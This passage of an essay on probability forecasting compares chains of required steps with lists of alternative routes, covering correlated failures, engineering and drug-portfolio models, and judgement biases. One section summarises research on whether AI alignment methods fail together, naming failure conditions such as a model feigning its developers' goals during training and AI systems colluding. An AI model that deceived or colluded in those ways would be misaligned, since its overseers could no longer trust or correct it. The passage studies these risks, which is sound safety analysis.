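An item belongs in the calculation only if it would be enough to bring about the outcome. Whole brain emulation meets this condition in principle. It requires a detailed scan, a way to turn the scan into a model, and hardware to run the model, so its probability is itself a product over three required steps. Many of the other listed routes are promising beginnings but would not be enough to bring about the outcome.

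The earlier example gave three routes to automated AI research: better scaffolding, a data flywheel, and learning from successful attempts. Suppose full automation also requires good judgement about research questions whose value takes years to emerge, and none of the three methods can teach it. Then all three routes lack the same step, and the forecaster should treat that step as a requirement for the whole outcome rather than part of each route. Writing out each route as a chain of steps makes shared steps easier to spot.

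Routes can also overlap so much that they hardly count as separate. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom gave a different list of five from the one in his book. He divided AI into three approaches (imitating principles of the brain, working from mathematics, and using brute computing power) and added whole brain emulation and the enhancement of human intelligence. Combining the two lists gives seven routes. If a forecaster treats the routes as independent and gives each a 20% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 67% with five routes and 79% with seven. The increase comes partly from dividing one entry into three, which adds no evidence that any route will work.

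The same article describes a closer connection between routes. Bostrom expected that attempts at whole brain emulation would probably help researchers build brain-inspired AI before emulation itself succeeded. This makes the two routes less distinct, but money spent on emulation would not be wasted if emulation failed. Such a connection raises the total probability that some route will work if the routes mainly share discoveries, and lowers it if they mainly share obstacles.

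A long list of attempts can contain few separate routes, as Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament shows. Gwern cites the search to show that a string of failures means little, since Edison needed only one success. But Edison was trying different materials for one component of one kind of lamp, so a problem elsewhere in the lamp could have made them all fail.

### Is anyone paying for it?

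A possible route contributes nothing to a forecast if nobody pursues it. Many people are pursuing AI as a whole. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that private investment in AI in 2025 was over twenty times its 2012 level, with six times as many research teams. Those figures don't show how many different approaches the money supports.

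Economists have studied when it makes sense to pay for several approaches at once. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

A paper that Nelson published in 1961 illustrates this with a new fighter aircraft, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the numbers. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which also works in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds its prototypes at the same time and then finishes one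 aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one. Nelson's assumptions give these results:

| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

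The second prototype is worth more than it costs, because it often saves the air force from having to finish a poor design. Each further prototype costs the same but adds less, because it helps only if all the earlier ones are poor. The second is useful in the 60% of cases in which the first is poor, but the fifth is useful only in the 13% of cases in which the first four are all poor. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

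The same pattern appears when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Scherer calculated the most profitable number of attempts for a project in which each has a 1% chance of success, roughly like testing molecules for a new drug. For one level of expected benefits, the best plan for making every attempt in a single year used 108 and had a 66% chance of success. The best plan spread over four years allowed up to 264 attempts, but the additional 156 raised the chance of success by only 27 percentage points, to 93%.

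These calculations treat the attempts as independent. Scherer warns that they may not be if a single organisation runs many projects but favours certain broad approaches, because more of the projects will then duplicate one another. Competition between organisations doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms can duplicate too much. A count of funded projects may therefore greatly exaggerate the number of routes.

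Funding for a route can also disappear before the route has failed. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, studied real projects and a computer simulation of the choice managers face. They describe parallel work as a way to gain information, keep options open and guard against a bad result until managers can make a clear choice. After that, managers have little reason to keep paying for the alternatives. If the chosen approach later stalls, the others may still be possible but years behind, so a forecaster who counts them as ready replacements will be too optimistic.

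### Can it arrive in time?

Nelson compared building several prototypes at once with building only one, but Scherer points out that the air force could also build one and start another only if the first is poor. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs an average of $80.4 million, less than any plan in the table, but takes 65.7 months. Trying routes one after another saves money but takes longer, and Scherer finds that the case for running them in parallel grows stronger as the expected benefits increase. AI companies expect enormous benefits, so they have a strong reason to try several approaches at once. In a poorly funded field, researchers may have to try the routes in turn, and a forecast with a near deadline should count only the routes they will reach by then.

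Much of Bostrom's list would take too long to count in a forecast for 2028. He thought the technologies for whole brain emulation might be ready by very roughly the middle of the century. One version of the AI path, rerunning evolution on computers, looked likely to need too much computing power for at least a hundred years unless someone made it far more efficient. Genetic enhancement would have to wait for the enhanced children to grow up. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that several paths should get there "eventually" and that he had no strong opinion about how long it would take.

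Gwern's checklist is less careful about time. It suggests extrapolating a technology's trend by twenty years and calls this a minor error of timing "in the grand scheme of things". That may be fair if the question is whether a technology will ever exist, but it isn't fair if the forecast gives a date.

### Routes that nobody has listed

Even a carefully tested list may omit the route that eventually works. A critic who knew only about vacuum tubes could not have listed the transistor. Giving unlisted routes zero probability would be wrong, but there is no formula for the right amount.

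How much a forecast should allow for unlisted routes depends partly on how broad the list is. Vinge's four categories cover most of what anyone could try, whereas a list of three particular training methods leaves plenty of room for others. Secrecy also matters. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), observe that many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, though this is less true of applied research, where companies keep more to themselves. An outsider's list of routes to better AI may therefore miss methods that the leading companies already use. New methods also take time to invent, test and develop, so a forecast for 2045 should allow much more for unlisted routes than a forecast for 2028. The best evidence would be a record of how often people solved similar problems by methods that were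 missing from experts' lists at the time.

In the earlier example, the three routes to automated AI research had a 58% chance of producing at least one success. Adding a 10% chance that an unlisted route works if all three fail raises the forecast to about 62%. If a critic then shows that none of the three can work, the forecast should fall to 10% or lower. If the forecaster still says 60%, the forecast was not based on the listed routes.

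Optimists abuse the allowance for unlisted routes when they answer every objection with "someone will find another way". People sometimes do this when they say that markets will get round a shortage of training data. They may be right in a particular case, but if they give the same answer however many routes fail, no evidence could change their forecast. Sceptics can do the same with unlisted obstacles. The allowance for these can be large even when the forecaster hopes for success, as in Kaufman's first cryonics estimate, which included a 75% chance of some unspecified failure.

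One safeguard is for forecasters to set their allowances for unknown obstacles and unknown routes before the argument starts, and to explain any later change. The four-step chain for automated AI research gave a probability of 48%, which a 10% chance of an unlisted obstacle would lower to 43%. If the sceptic allows only for unknown obstacles and the optimist only for unknown routes, the gap between their forecasts grows from 10 percentage points to 19, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

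## How shared causes change both calculations

On 5 May 1983, all three engines of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 stopped over the sea after it left Miami for Nassau. Mechanics had replaced a small detector in each engine's oil system and left out the rubber seals every time, so all three engines leaked oil. The crew shut down one engine when its oil pressure fell. When the gauges then showed all three engines running out of oil, the crew suspected the gauges, because three separate leaks at once seemed almost impossible. After the other two engines stopped, the crew restarted the first and landed safely in Miami.

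The crew's reasoning would have been sound if the leaks had been independent. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three engines will fail together once in a trillion flights. But if a maintenance mistake makes all three fail once in a million flights, a triple failure is about a million times more likely. Each engine was a separate route to staying in the air, and the maintenance mistake was a shared cause of failure.

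### Five routes and five steps

Suppose five independent routes lead to an outcome and each has a 30% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one works is about 83%.

Now suppose that every route depends on the same condition, which holds only half the time. If it holds, each route works 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, none of them works. Each route still has a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6), so a forecaster who examined the routes one at a time would notice no difference. But the probability that at least one works is now

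0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) = 49%.

Five more routes of the same kind would raise the independent estimate to 97%, but would leave the shared-condition estimate just under 50%, because that estimate can't exceed the probability that the condition holds, however many routes are added.

The general rule, which uses conditional probabilities, gives the same answer. The first route has a 30% chance of working. If it fails, the shared condition probably doesn't hold, so the second route's chance drops to 17%. The chance keeps falling with each failure, to 8% for the third route, 4% for the fourth and 1.5% for the fifth, by which point the condition almost certainly doesn't hold.

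A chain changes in the opposite direction. Five independent steps at 70% each give a chain estimate of 0.7⁵, or 17%. Suppose instead that the forecaster doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard. In half of all possible worlds it is easy and each step has a 95% chance, and in the other half it is hard and each step has a 45% chance. The average for each step is still 70%, but the probability that all five succeed is

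0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ = 40%.

Nearly all of this comes from the easy worlds, where the whole chain succeeds 77% of the time, compared with less than 2% in the hard worlds. Each success is evidence that the world is easy, so the conditional probabilities of the five steps rise from 70% to 79%, 86%, 90% and 93%.

Positive dependence, in which one success makes another more likely, therefore weakens a many-routes argument and strengthens a chain, because successes and failures each tend to occur together. On average, 1.5 of the five routes work whether or not they share the condition. With the shared condition, however, all five fail more often, and several work at once more often, which doesn't help someone who needs only one success.

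These comparisons keep the probability of each part fixed. But shared discoveries can also make individual routes more likely to work, so the total probability may still rise. Bostrom, for example, expected brain emulation to lead to discoveries that AI researchers could use.

Negative dependence has the reverse effects. If two routes each have a 30% chance of working, but they compete for the same researchers so that only one can work, the chance that at least one works is 60%, compared with 51% if they were independent. When required steps compete for the same money, the chance of completing all of them is lower than the product of their individual probabilities.

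Dependence also affects which probabilities are most worth raising. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026), a simulated investor backs 40 start-ups and hopes for at least one huge success. If the start-ups are independent, doubling each one's chance from 2% to 4% cuts the risk of having no huge success from 44.5% to 19.6%. If they are correlated, the risk falls only from 54.6% to 33.4%. In the five-route example, raising the chance of the condition from 50% to 60% would add about ten percentage points to the total, while raising each route's chance from 60% to 80% when the condition holds would add less than one.

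Shared causes are not a reason to adjust a calculation that already uses conditional probabilities. The earlier estimate for automated AI research gave its three routes probabilities of 30%, 25% and 20%, each assuming that the previous routes had failed. Lowering those numbers again for correlation would count the same dependence twice.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear power stations have spare pumps, valves and generators, and engineers have to estimate how often the spares will fail together. They call this common-cause failure. The simplest model divides a component's total failure probability, Q, into an independent part and a shared part. The fraction that is shared is β, and when a shared failure happens, every component in the group fails. For n components,

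P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ.

Suppose three pumps each have a 1% chance of failing (Q). If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a million. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables all the pumps (β = 10%), all three fail about one time in a thousand, and almost all of that probability comes from the shared cause (βQ). Adding a fourth pump would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

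The formula is an approximation for rare failures. Forecasters usually deal with common ones, for which the exact version is

P(all n fail) = C + (1 − C)Fⁿ,

where C is the probability of the shared failure and F is the probability that a component fails for its own reasons when there is no shared failure. The five-route example is a case of this, with C at 50% and F at 40%. Each route fails 70% of the time and the shared condition accounts for 50 of those 70 points, so β is 71%.

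The model needs only two inputs, but it leaves out cases in which a shared cause disables only some of the components, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in a handbook for its analysts. Plant operators have mostly replaced the model with more detailed methods. The NRC still considers it useful when there is little information about shared failures, which is the usual situation in AI forecasting.

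The NRC uses the *alpha-factor* model, which also covers events where some but not all of the components fail. Analysts count past failure events and calculate what fraction involved one component, two components and so on. Suppose that in groups of three pumps, 95% of failure events involved one pump, 3% involved two and 2% involved all three. If each pump again fails 1% of the time, the chance that all three fail is about 0.02%, roughly 200 times what it would be if the pumps failed independently. The rare triple events account for nearly all of that chance.

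Before using either model, analysts must decide which components belong in the same group. The US standard for these analyses tells engineers to look for shared service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. But NRC analysts have no detailed guidance on how to weigh these factors, so the grouping depends partly on experience. The handbook warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. It also describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant, where two kinds of feedwater pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a steam turbine, shared a vulnerable part, the packing, which failed on both. Routes to an AI capability can overlap in the same way if two companies use different methods but need the same scarce chips.

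Grouping can also exaggerate the danger. Some of the NRC's models put the same generator in several overlapping groups, which can count one shared risk more than once.

### A single hidden factor

Many shared causes help or hinder without deciding everything. A *single-factor Gaussian copula* represents this by giving every route a hidden score. Part of the score is a factor M that all the routes share, such as how hard the underlying problem is, and the rest is the route's own luck. Both parts follow a bell curve, and a route works if its total score is high enough. If p is a route's overall chance of working and ρ is the correlation between any two scores, then for a given value of M

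P(a route works) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The routes are independent once M is known, so for each value of M the forecaster can calculate the chance that they all fail, then average those chances over M's bell curve.

A route with p at 30% and ρ at 0.5 has a 23% chance of working when M is average. The chance rises to 60% if M is one standard deviation above average and falls to 4% if M is one standard deviation below. Five such routes have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, or 75% if ρ is 0.2.

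In *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, Lo and Siah used this kind of model to simulate an investment fund that buys 23 early-stage drugs for rare diseases. They argued that drugs working through similar biological mechanisms are likely to have similar results, whereas previous studies of such funds had assumed that the drugs succeed or fail independently.

As they raised the correlation from 0 to 0.4, the chance that the fund would default on its riskier bonds rose from 0.20% to 0.87%. The chance that shareholders would lose money rose from 10.9% to 24.4%, but the chance of annual returns above 25% also rose, from 6.7% to 20.2%. Outcomes bunched together as they did in the five-route example. The holders of the safest bonds were hardly affected, because the fund paid them first.

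Lo and Siah chose a correlation of 0.20 for their main results. They searched the literature for a historical estimate and found none, so they argued that the correlation should be weak because many rare diseases have unrelated genetic causes. The correlation is hard to estimate in any use of the model because nobody can observe the hidden scores. It is also easy to mistake for the correlation between outcomes, which is lower. When p is 30%, a correlation of 0.5 between scores produces a correlation of only about 0.32 between outcomes. The bell curve is also a poor fit for rare disasters because, unless ρ is 1, the rarer the failures, the closer the model comes to treating them as independent.

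### The beta-binomial model

The *beta-binomial* model has no hidden scores. It assumes that all the routes have the same success rate but that the forecaster doesn't know what it is. The forecaster's uncertainty about the rate follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b. The average success rate is a / (a + b), and the correlation between the outcomes of any two routes is 1 / (a + b + 1). After i failures in a row, the next route fails with a probability of

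(b + i) / (a + b + i).

Multiplying these terms gives the probability that every route fails. With an average of 30% and a correlation of 0.2, a is 1.2 and b is 2.8. The five failure probabilities are then 70%, 76%, 80%, 83% and 85%. Their product is 30%, so the chance that at least one route works is 70%. At a correlation of 0.5, this chance falls to 53%. Five independent routes would give an 83% chance, which takes ten routes to reach at a correlation of 0.2.

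Even a modest correlation between routes can lower their chances after earlier failures by about as much as forecasters often estimate by intuition. If three routes each have a 30% chance of success and a correlation of 0.17, the first has a 30% chance, the second has a 25% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 21% chance if both fail. These are almost exactly the numbers in the earlier example of automated AI research.

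The same calculations work for chains. If five routes each fail 70% of the time, and five steps each succeed 70% of the time with the same dependence, then the chance that all the routes fail equals the chance that all the steps succeed. The two columns therefore add up to 100%.

| Model | At least one of five routes at 30% | All of five steps at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 17% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.2 between scores | 75% | 25% |
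| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.2 between outcomes | 70% | 30% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 between scores | 63% | 37% |
| Beta-binomial, correlation 0.5 between outcomes | 53% | 47% |

The beta-binomial treats the parts as interchangeable, so it can't represent two routes that resemble each other and a third that is quite different. Knowing the correlation also isn't enough to determine the chance of at least one success. In the example of the shared condition, any two routes have a correlation of 0.43 and the chance of at least one success is 49%. A beta-binomial with the same average and correlation gives 57%.

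The gap widens as the number of routes grows. In the beta-binomial and copula models, the probability of success approaches 100%, however slowly, but with a shared condition it never passes 50%. Before choosing a model, a forecaster should ask whether there is a possible state of the world in which no route could work, because the probability of such a state matters more than any correlation.

### Vaccines and nested causes

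Some routes have more in common than others. In 2020 governments had to decide which COVID-19 vaccines to pay for before anyone knew which would work. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, advised them with a model in which a vaccine could fail at four levels. The probabilities are those the economists used in August 2020:

- No vaccine can work if the virus itself makes vaccination too difficult. They gave a 90% chance that there was no such problem.
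- A whole *platform*, or type of vaccine technology, can fail. They gave an 80% chance of success to platforms with a long record, 60% to RNA vaccines, which regulators had never approved for human use before the pandemic, and 40% to DNA vaccines.
- A subcategory of a platform can fail. Each had an 80% chance of success.
- An individual candidate can fail. Its chance of success was 50% if it was already in phase 3 trials, 32% in phase 2, 23% in phase 1 and 14% before human trials.

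Success meant more than passing the trials. The manufacturer also had to produce the vaccine on a large scale within a short time.

A candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any level, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of avoiding a problem at each level. A phase 3 candidate on an established platform had a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 29%, while an RNA candidate at the same stage had a 22% chance. All candidates share the first risk, those on the same platform also share the second, and those in the same subcategory share the first three. These shared risks determine how strongly any two candidates' outcomes are correlated, so nobody has to choose a correlation separately.

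Suppose a government backs four phase 3 candidates, all on established platforms. With these probabilities, its chance of getting at least one vaccine depends heavily on which four it chooses. The last column gives the limit of that chance if the government could add any number of candidates and subcategories within the same restriction.

| How the four candidates are related | At least one succeeds | Limit with more candidates |
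|---|---|---|
| Same subcategory | 54% | 58% |
| Same platform, four subcategories | 63% | 72% |
| Four platforms | 71% | 90% |
| Independent | 74% | 100% |

Spreading the money over four platforms recovers most of what the shared risks take away. For this reason, and because no candidate had more than a 50% chance of success, Ahuja and colleagues recommended large, varied portfolios. In their main calculation, the best portfolio for the United States had 27 candidates.

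They also tested a higher correlation by doubling the probability of failure at the subcategory level and halving it for individual candidates. The average country's best portfolio then grew from about 9 candidates to about 14. They intended this change to leave each vaccine's overall chance of success the same, but on their baseline numbers, a phase 1 candidate's chance of getting through both levels rises from 18% to 37%. The expected benefits also rose, which would be odd if only the correlation had changed. Because the test raised both the correlation and the chances of success, we can't tell how much each contributed to the result.

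Several vaccines succeeded, but a single round of successes can't show whether the original numbers were right. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that they might have been lucky or might have underestimated either the chances of success or the correlation.

### Where the numbers can come from

The best source of estimates is a record of past failures. US nuclear power stations have reported theirs for decades, but recent events are few. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for safety but makes estimation harder. The paper also reports that dependence varies greatly with the cause of failure. Its starting estimates for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, were two to three times higher than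 the general ones, while those for faults inside a component were about half as high. A figure for β from one setting may therefore be badly wrong in another.

Drug developers have much larger records. In *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) examined 47,546 drugs that acted on 3,464 biological targets, an average of almost 14 drugs per target. A drug was much more likely to be approved if other drugs with the same target had been. This is direct evidence of the shared cause that Lo and Siah had to assume.

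Conter and Ion's results also show that dependence can be small among routes that really differ. When they drew drugs at random, 79% of one-drug portfolios had no approvals, compared with less than 1% of 20-drug portfolios. If the drugs were independent, 0.79²⁰, or about 0.9%, of the 20-drug portfolios would have no approvals, so random selection came close to independence. When they instead filled portfolios with all the drugs for a few targets, returns were worse relative to risk in every year they studied.

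Where there are no records, forecasters can ask experts. For *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, Gouglas and Marsh (2021) obtained expert estimates of the chance of success for 16 vaccine technology projects. But separate probabilities don't show how the projects are connected, so forecasters also need to ask how the estimate for one project would change if another failed.

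The answer can be converted into a correlation. If two routes are equally likely to work, the correlation between their outcomes equals the proportion by which the second route's chance falls when the first one fails. An expert who would lower the second route's chance from 30% to 24% is assuming a correlation of 0.2, and one who would lower it to 15% is assuming 0.5. Such answers will probably understate the dependence, since people tend to revise their estimates too little when they only imagine a result.

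A third method is to list what each route assumes and estimate any assumption they all share only once. In the five-route example, suppose every route to the AI capability needs chip production to keep growing, investors to keep paying and governments not to intervene. If these assumptions are independent and have chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, the shared condition that all three hold has a chance of about 50%.

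Listing the shared assumptions suits AI forecasting better than a correlation coefficient, because a critic can dispute a named assumption. But the list is also a chain, so multiplying its probabilities can lead to the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, if chip production keeps growing, investors are probably still paying, so multiplying the two unconditional probabilities would set the ceiling too low.

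### Do AI safety methods fail together?

AI developers combine several safety methods, hoping that at least one will work if the others fail. This is a many-routes argument for safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the methods always failed together, they would all fail 10% of the time.

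To find out which is closer to the truth, they took seven methods of alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend, and seven conditions in which such methods might fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, which includes any loss of performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- A system learns early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
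- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system misbehave in many other areas ("emergent misalignment").
- Judging whether a task has been done well is not much easier than doing it.
- What a system learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

For every pair, they reasoned from the published research about whether the condition could defeat the method. The table gives their totals.

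| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
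| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity that represents concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |

The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models, but all five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two. Using all three therefore gives much less protection than three independent methods would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses but are costly, and competing companies may not want to pay for them. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalization is the only one of the seven conditions that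 could clearly defeat both. That condition is also the most widely shared and could defeat every method except Scientist AI.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the judgements in it are shaky. For instance, they list iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Counting both would raise its total from two to four.

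The totals also don't show how strongly the methods' failures are correlated. Dung and Mai count a condition if it gives a method a "non-negligible" chance of failing, so two methods can share a condition without failing in the same cases. Calculating the correlation would require estimating how likely each condition is and how often each method fails when it occurs. Suppose dangerous generalization has a 10% chance of occurring and, when it occurs, debate and representation engineering each fail half the time. The chance that both fail from this cause is 5% if their failures always coincide, but 2.5% if their failures are independent once the condition has occurred.

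## What experiments show about judging steps and alternatives

The models above are useful only to forecasters who do the arithmetic. Many people who hear a chain estimate or a many-routes argument judge the outcome by feel instead. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s and found that people sometimes overestimate an outcome's probability and sometimes underestimate it, depending largely on whether they judge the outcome as a whole or one part at a time.

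### Betting on marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets on a single event and bets on a series of events. The bets included these three:

| Bet | True probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

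Each marble went back into the bag before the next draw, so the draws were independent. Most people preferred the run of seven to the single draw, and the single draw to the bet on at least one red. Both times they chose the bet less likely to win. The probabilities in each pair differ by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but not its size. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the same pattern in studies where people state probabilities: they tend to overestimate the chance that all of several things happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

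The chances of winning the two longer bets add up to 100%, because drawing at least one red marble from the 10% bag is exactly as likely as drawing at least one white marble from the 90% bag, which would break the run of seven reds. Overestimating the chance of the run and underestimating the chance of a break in it are therefore the same mistake, too much confidence that a series of likely events will all happen.

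### Why both camps can cite the result

Tversky and Kahneman explain the mistake by *anchoring*, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then what the percentage was. The median answer was 25% after the wheel showed 10, and 45% after it showed 65. In the marble bets, people start from the probability of a single draw and don't come down far enough from 90% or go up far enough from 10%.

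An anchor can also come from an unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Someone who multiplies the first two or three probabilities in a chain and then guesses the final product will probably also stay too close to the partial result, which makes the estimate too high.

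Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea to plans and risks. Developing a new product requires a series of successes, so people will be too optimistic about finishing it on time. A nuclear reactor can malfunction if any essential component fails, so people will underestimate the danger.

In a dispute about AI, a sceptic can cite the first example to argue that people who find every step plausible will overestimate the probability of the whole chain, while an opponent can cite the second to argue that people who find every route doubtful will underestimate the chance that one of them works. Neither has shown that the other's forecast is wrong, because the same event can be described as a series of required steps or as a set of alternative routes. In the earlier example of automated AI research, the four steps had probabilities between 70% and 95%, and the three routes between 20% and 30%. Someone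 who only glanced at these figures might guess 75% for the steps and 35% for the routes, but the calculated probabilities were 48% and 58%.

Anchoring therefore predicts the reverse of the usual pattern, in which chains of required steps give low probabilities and lists of alternative routes give high ones. This prediction doesn't contradict what Yudkowsky wrote about the multiple-stage fallacy, because he was describing people who, like Silver, multiply the probabilities of the steps.

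### What people miss when a branch is missing

Engineers use fault trees to set out the ways something can go wrong. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a shortened version with only three of the named branches. Everyone estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch they saw. The instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

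If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Who saw a shortened tree, and what it left out | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
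| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still visible. Among students who saw the first shortened tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since on the same shortened tree the mechanics made about 41% of the necessary adjustment and the students only 16%. But the mechanics still made less than half of the adjustment, and their groups had only 13 and 16 members.

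In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail overall. Readers may likewise underestimate the probability of an AI capability if they see only three of six routes to it, and overestimate it if they see only three of six obstacles. In both cases, even a forecaster who remembers to allow for unlisted possibilities is likely to allow too little.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered ambiguity and credibility as possible reasons besides forgetting. People may be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

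Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. This is a reason to be careful with lists like Bostrom's in The Conversation, where AI appears as three routes instead of one. Even a reader who does no calculation may form a higher estimate.

### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If H is one possibility and A is the alternative, then

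judged probability of H = support for H / (support for H + support for A).

Replacing a general description with a list of cases, which the theory calls *unpacking*, usually increases its support. This can happen even if the audience already knows every case on the list. Suppose "some route will work" and "no route will work" each have a support of 2, so the judged probability of success is 50%. If a speaker lists the routes and this raises the support for success to 3, the probability rises to 60%. If the speaker instead lists the obstacles and this raises the support for failure to 3, it falls to 40%.

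Doctors make this kind of error too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and "none of the above" averaged 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, listed before "none of the above". Those three and "none of the above" should also have added up to 50%, but they came to 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors knew that their answers had to total 100%, but this did not remove the bias, because the added probability was taken from the diagnoses already listed.

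When nothing forces the answers to add up, the total can grow very large. In the same paper, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
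| Total | 164% |

All four figures were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so the judgments were inaccurate as well as inconsistent. But when medical students judged only whether the same patient would survive his hospital stay or die during it, one group put survival at 78% and another put death at 21%, for a total of 99%. People overestimated a specific outcome when it was set against several unnamed ones, not whenever they judged a probability.

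When a forecaster asks whether a step in a chain will succeed or fail, the question has only two answers, so unpacking should not distort the judgment much. Asking separately for the chance that the project fails because of money, the law or the technology is much more like the question about the heart patient.

### Lists that lower an estimate

Later experiments found that unpacking doesn't always raise a probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues report in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples made no difference and listing unusual ones lowered the estimate. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The explanation is that "a disease" makes people think of the most typical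 diseases, while the list replaces them with weaker examples. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz identify conditions in *A note on superadditive probability judgment* in which people's probabilities for all the possibilities add up to less than 100%.

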